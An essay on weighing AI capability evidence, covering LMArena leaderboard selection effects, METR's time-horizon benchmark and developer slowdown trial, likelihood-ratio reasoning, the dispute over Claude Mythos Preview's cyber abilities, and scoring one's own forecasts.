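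To show how much luck could matter, the team entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can enter many versions and publish the best scorer will tend to publish one that got lucky. The margins were about 20 points either way, and with that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

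A 20-point gain on the leaderboard would raise a model's expected share of votes by less than three percentage points. Hardly any user would notice the difference, but it could move the model up several places.

A company can also learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data mixtures with different shares of LMArena data, then tested it on a benchmark built from similar requests. When 70% of the training data came from LMArena, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons, up from 23.5% with none. It improved little on other tasks. The Decoder reports that LMArena's operators saw no harm in companies using its data to suit "millions of people's preferences". That is a fair defence if the aim is to please users, but a weaker one if readers take the leaderboard as a ranking of ability.

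The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one it offered for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under a policy dated April 2026, a company must confirm in writing that the version it tests before release is the one it will release. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Companies may still try several private versions, but according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score stays preliminary until the model has collected fresh votes. The fresh votes correct for much of the luck, because a version that won by chance is unlikely to be as lucky again.

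The site also publishes its ranking software, some of its data, and a log of changes to its methods. The *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that in October 2026 Arena replaced simple rules for spotting agents' failed commands, because the rules had sometimes counted correct tests as failures.

More votes can't correct a mistake that most voters share, and they make the wrong result look more certain. Suppose 101 people vote independently between a right answer and a wrong one. If each has a 60% chance of picking the right answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the wrong answer is more persuasive, and each has only a 40% chance of picking the right one, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

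Public voting is therefore most useful for qualities that voters can judge on the spot, such as whether an answer is clear or a web page looks good. A few accountants would judge answers about tax law better than a large number of ordinary voters would.

### What users judge well

Users are the best judges of whether an answer suits them. If a novelist dislikes a model's dialogue, no benchmark score can show she is wrong. People can also reliably notice a large change in their own field, such as when every earlier model failed at a job and a new one does it properly week after week.

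People can also be quite good at estimating how long tasks will take, even when they misjudge how much difference AI makes. In the larger experiment by Yu and colleagues, people expected the tasks to take 99 seconds without AI, and they took 93.7. With AI, people expected 43.3 seconds, and the tasks took 86.2. METR's developers also misjudged the difference AI made, but they had a reasonable sense of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

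That suggests people could improve a personal trial by writing down, before starting a job with AI, how long it would take without it, and then timing the whole job, including the prompts, waiting and corrections. A translator might estimate 60 minutes for a contract, feel that AI had halved the time, and find that the job actually took 52. She couldn't conclude much from one contract, but after 30 she would have a much better idea of how much time she was saving.

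Her estimates could still be wrong, especially for long jobs or ones she has stopped doing by hand. To check them, she could do about half of her next 20 contracts without AI, tossing a coin for each one to decide. If she can't bear to work without AI, she has learned that she values the help, but not how much time it saves.

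## How to combine the three when they disagree

The translator who times her contracts may get a result that conflicts with both the leaderboards and the demonstrations she reads about. She can weigh all three by stating a claim, giving it a starting probability, and adjusting that probability for each piece of evidence.

The claim has to be narrow enough to turn out false, such as "this model produces a usable draft translation of my contracts at least nine times in ten" rather than "AI can translate contracts." Because the narrower claim is about reliability, a single brilliant translation is only weak evidence for it. A buyer can base her starting probability on similar cases. If about three of the last ten tools she bought lived up to a promise like this, 30% is reasonable.

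The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. At 30%, the odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Each piece of evidence then changes them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. A viral post of a perfect translation has a ratio close to 1, because somebody would probably have had one to post whether or not the claim was true.

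She can calculate the ratio for her own trial if she decides how often the model would produce a usable draft if the claim were false. Suppose it would do so six times in ten. Each usable draft is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and each unusable one is a quarter as likely (0.1 ÷ 0.4). The table shows how the results from ten contracts would change a starting probability of 30%.

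| Usable drafts | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| **10 of 10** | 58 | 96% |
| **9 of 10** | 9.6 | 80% |
| **8 of 10** | 1.6 | 41% |
| **7 of 10** | 0.27 | 10% |

One bad draft outweighs three good ones. The ratio also depends on how often she assumes an inadequate model would succeed. If she assumes eight times in ten, nine usable drafts give a ratio of only 1.4, and she needs a much longer trial to tell whether the model is good enough.

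### Three reports from one company

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose she starts again at 30% and reads three reports on the day a model comes out: a table of benchmark scores, a video of a demonstration, and a review by someone with early access. She thinks each is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

If the reports are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and her probability rises to 92%. If all three repeat the company's own account, the second and third would have appeared whether or not that account was right, so she should count the account only once, and her probability rises to 56%. If the reports are partly independent, she has to ask how much more likely the second is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that she has already seen the first.

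| How the reports are related | Combined ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 92% |
| **Partly independent** | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 74% |
| **All repeat one account** | 3 | 56% |

Launch reports are often closer to the bottom row than they appear. The company usually chooses the benchmarks, the settings, the demonstration and the people who get early access. Reviewers may read the company's claims before trying the model and follow its advice on how to use it, and those who want early access again have a reason to be favorable. All three reports may also describe a version of the model that customers won't get.

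Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview with the company's own findings, benchmark results and reports from partner organisations. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for the partners and other participants to use the model. The partners ran the model on their own software, so their reports add to Anthropic's evidence, but Anthropic chose the partners and published the announcement. A useful check is to ask whether each report would have come out the same way if the company had made an honest mistake.

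Forecasts can rely on the same data too. The AI Futures Project moved one forecaster's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it had switched to METR's enlarged suite of tasks and added newly tested models. The post *How to game the METR plot* complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". Ten forecasters who all extend METR's chart are giving separate opinions about one set of measurements.

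### Why METR's own results disagreed

In 2025, METR's own results seemed to conflict. Its benchmark put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, and the developers in its trial thought AI had made them faster, but the trial found that it had slowed them down. Becker (2025), one of the trial's leaders, discussed ways to reconcile these results in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*. Becker and colleagues had also examined 20 factors that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other nine.

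The table combines the main candidates from the talk and the trial.

| Candidate explanation | What METR found |
|---|---|
| **Hourly pay gave developers little reason to hurry** | Becker saw no convincing sign of it in the screen recordings |
| **They were still learning the tools** | No clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor |
| **They knew their projects too well to need help** | AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best |
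| **The projects were too big and messy for AI** | Developers said so; the projects averaged over a million lines of code |
| **AI's work needed too much checking** | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions |
| **METR's testers got more out of the models** | Unclear: developers used few tokens, but so did people in studies that found a speed-up |
| **Handing over one step loses context needed for the next** | Becker thinks this contributed, but METR didn't measure it |

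Becker also suggested that a model may have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before people can accept its work without careful checking. That is a guess, but it would explain how a model could do well on a benchmark and still save no time. If a model is right 80% of the time, a developer has to inspect every answer, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) directly tested another possible explanation, that automatic marking leaves out much of the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects and passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its solutions and found none ready to use. Even the four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most of them had poor documentation or formatting.

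The real tasks took people 1.3 hours on average, so a model with a one-hour time horizon should pass somewhat fewer than half of them, and it did. Making the code work therefore doesn't seem to have been much harder in the real tasks than in METR's benchmark tasks. The difference came from everything else a maintainer expects.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 solutions usable, compared with about 78 minutes to do the whole task. A developer who spent more than the remaining 36 minutes writing prompts, waiting and working out what the agent had done would have been faster alone. The repair times are rough guesses by METR's staff, and the two projects have unusually high standards, but the estimates show how a fairly capable agent could slow an expert down.

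The benchmark and the trial can therefore both be accurate. The benchmark measured whether a model could get code working on self-contained tasks, timed against people new to them, while the trial measured how fast experts finished real work in projects they knew well. Becker believes AI helped him on smaller projects he knew less well, so developers elsewhere may also have been right about their own work. The trial participants' estimates are harder to defend because they concerned the same tasks that METR had timed.

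Running another trial is an obvious way to learn more, but each design has a weakness. METR (2026) considered assigning whole developers, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from holding back tasks they prefer to do with AI, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. Trials are also slow. METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running one on AI and biology. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-life effects.

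### Three common patterns

When the sources disagree, the pattern of disagreement suggests which cause to check first. The last column of the table gives a test whose result should depend on the cause.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| **High scores, poor experience** | The grader ignores qualities the user needs; the model lacks context; the user has a weaker version or setting; the model saw the answers in training | Give the exact version that earned the score some finished jobs, first with a short prompt and then with all the background |
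| **A striking feat, flat scores** | Many failed attempts or much human help; a task with unusually clear tests; a benchmark with no room left or too small a budget | Repeat the feat with changed details, then try a similar job without ready-made tests |
| **Strong experience, flat scores** | A better scaffold; a saturated benchmark; a user who has learned to prompt; a more pleasing style | Run old and new models in old and new scaffolds on the same saved tasks, and judge the answers blind |

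OpenAI's o3 is an early example of the first pattern. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that its benchmark results in December 2024 were far better than expected, but that its release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. The easiest test for a user in that position is to give the model more background. If the answers improve a lot, the model was able to do the work but lacked information about it. If they remain poor, the benchmark probably measures something the user doesn't need.

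In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research offers an explanation of the second pattern. When a task is quick and easy to check, an agent can write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passes them, so bad decisions along the way do little lasting damage. On other tasks, the agent may never notice that it has made a bad decision.

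In spring 2026 Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were about 20 times as long on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, he thought they were a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which would mean about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on the randomly picked ones. An impressive demonstration and a modest score could therefore both be accurate for the same model.

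Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from his own trials. In two large software projects, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. He didn't say what the projects were, so outsiders can't repeat the trials, and he had spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents. But his explanation implies that the advantage should shrink when the agent has no good way to check its own work, and anyone can test that.

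For the third pattern, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that AI's practical abilities changed dramatically between April and December 2025, and that much of the change didn't come from better models. It criticises METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex. But METR's methods page lists both among the scaffolds METR can choose from, so the criticism may apply only to some of its measurements.

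A user can separate the two influences with 20 saved tasks. The numbers here are invented.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **New model** | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Someone who upgraded the model and the scaffold at once would see a jump from 8 to 15 and might credit the new model, even though nearly all of the gain came from the scaffold. A benchmark that kept the old scaffold would accurately show almost no progress from the model.

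### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap in hacking?

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, which it didn't plan to release to the public, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic described three flaws found with the model, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The software's developers had already fixed all three. That is strong evidence for the existence claim that people using the model could find old and serious flaws. But the disagreement was about a trend claim, that the model was a large advance over earlier ones.

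Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published in June, splits that claim in two. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in a program. Exploiting it means making the weakness do something its developers never intended. The two claims can be made precise enough to weigh separately:

- **Exploiting:** the model was at least three months ahead of the earlier trend.
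- **Finding:** on the same budget, it would find at least twice as many real flaws as the best earlier model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

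In May, AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

That month, METR added an early version to its time-horizon chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This estimate provides little evidence about either claim, because the suite consists mostly of general software work and the whole interval fits inside the one for Opus 4.6. In a January note, a METR researcher had already asked readers to take such ranges seriously, writing that when METR publishes error bars, "we mean those error bars" (METR, 2026).

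The old flaws that Anthropic described make an impressive demonstration, but Anthropic picked them, and outsiders couldn't run the model to find out how often it failed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who didn't doubt some of the results but found the conditions and the human role unclear. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result weakens the case for a leap in capability but doesn't refute it.

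Epoch AI collected mixed reports of hands-on testing from organisations with access to the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model did better than earlier tools. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had reportedly examined it already, so there may have been little left to find.

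Epoch AI then combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had argued that the two models were equally good, but Epoch AI found that several comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and that several of the benchmarks were close to saturation. The sceptics' reports therefore also shared an origin.

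No benchmark for finding flaws had enough room left to show further improvement, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. It exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. A better model could have caused this surge, but so could a sudden rise in spending on the search, and Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in exploiting flaws was real but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered most.

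The next table shows one way to turn this evidence into odds. The ratios are illustrative guesses, and both claims start at 30% because large jumps ahead of a trend are uncommon.

| Evidence | Exploiting | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's launch claims, scores and examples, counted once** | 2 | 2 |
| **AISI's tests** | 3 | 1.2 |
| **METR's time horizon** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Epoch AI's index** | 3 | 1 |
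| **The surge in recorded flaws** | 1 | 1.3 |
| **Curl's experience** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Combined ratio** | 21.6 | 1.9 |
| **Probability, starting from 30%** | 90% | 45% |

The index would deserve a higher ratio on its own, but it includes AISI's results, which already have their own row, and scores reported by Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called the model a "step-change" at exploiting flaws, but they were writing for Anthropic, so their report adds less than an outsider's would.

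In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin wrote that he was "50/50" on the title question. Giving a number was helpful, but a single number for both abilities can obscure strong evidence on one and weak evidence on the other. It also makes it harder to see what to test next. A tester could settle the claim about finding flaws by giving Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same budget to search the same unexamined programs, then counting confirmed flaws and false alarms.

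### The case against putting numbers on it

The ratios in that table are guesses, because nobody can measure how likely curl's maintainers were to be unimpressed if the model was a leap. A person who wants to reach 90% can choose ratios that lead there, or leave out inconvenient evidence, and the result will look more scientific than an honest "probably".

People also disagree widely about the ratios, and multiplying them can't settle who is right. In a discussion under a Transformer article on METR's chart, one critic insisted that "the proper update is zero", which amounts to a ratio of 1. But the AI Futures Project moves its forecasts when the same chart changes.

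The objection is correct about precision, but someone who reads the same reports and feels convinced has also weighed them, without showing how. Writing the ratios down lets a critic point to the one that seems wrong, and makes it harder to count one company's account three times. The forecasters and the critic of METR's chart can at least see that they disagree about how much the measurements show, and can look for a result they would predict differently.

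A reader can also check how much the guesses matter by changing them. Suppose all the evidence about Mythos Preview is only half as strong as the table assumes, so that each ratio becomes its square root. The probability for exploiting flaws then falls from 90% to 67%, and for finding them from 45% to 37%. If the evidence is twice as strong, so that each ratio is squared, the probabilities are over 99% and 60%. The first claim is more likely than not in every case, though "67% to 99%" describes the result better than "90%". The second could be above or below 50%, so running the test with equal budgets would be more useful than arguing further about the existing evidence.

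Formal odds are unnecessary when one piece of evidence is decisive, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026, or when a good trial would take less time than the arithmetic. They are most useful when several weak reports agree, because people are then most tempted to treat repetition as confirmation.

### Keeping score

The best way to make better guesses is to keep a record of how earlier ones turned out. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a bit less than 20 hours, and she added a few in case progress had sped up. By March that forecast looked too low, and she was guessing more than 100 hours. She had also predicted a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index by year's end, but Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

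Forecasters should not always expect more progress. When Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. But if she had corrected for that by lowering all her benchmark forecasts for 2026, she would have done worse.

Greenblatt's record also has errors in both directions. Early in 2025 he thought very fast progress was plausible, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress was still somewhat faster than the historical rate, but he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. In spring 2026 he raised it to just under 30%. One mistake he named was expecting time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, rather than 20. He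 called his guesses "reflectively unstable", so a reader shouldn't make much of the difference between 25% and 30%.

Short-range forecasts are so useful because nobody can score a forecast about 2029 yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues for precise, checkable forecasts that include intermediate predictions. Anthropic had said it expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Without intermediate predictions, a reader has little to check until the deadline, and people may then disagree about what "match" means.

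The Brier score is a simple way to score probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If someone gives ten claims an 80% chance each and eight come true, the score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Giving all ten claims 95% would score 0.18, because the two misses add so much to the average.

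The record for each claim should include the date, the exact wording, the starting probability, the ratio for each piece of evidence, and the result that would settle the claim. It should also include what happens if the measuring instrument fails, as METR's old suite did above 16 hours.

After a few dozen claims, the translator can use her record to improve the ratios. Suppose 20 of the 40 claims she followed about new models came true and 20 didn't. An impressive launch video accompanied 12 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones, so the videos were 1.5 times as common when the claim was true (60% ÷ 40%). If she has been giving each video a ratio of 3, she now has a reason to use 1.5.
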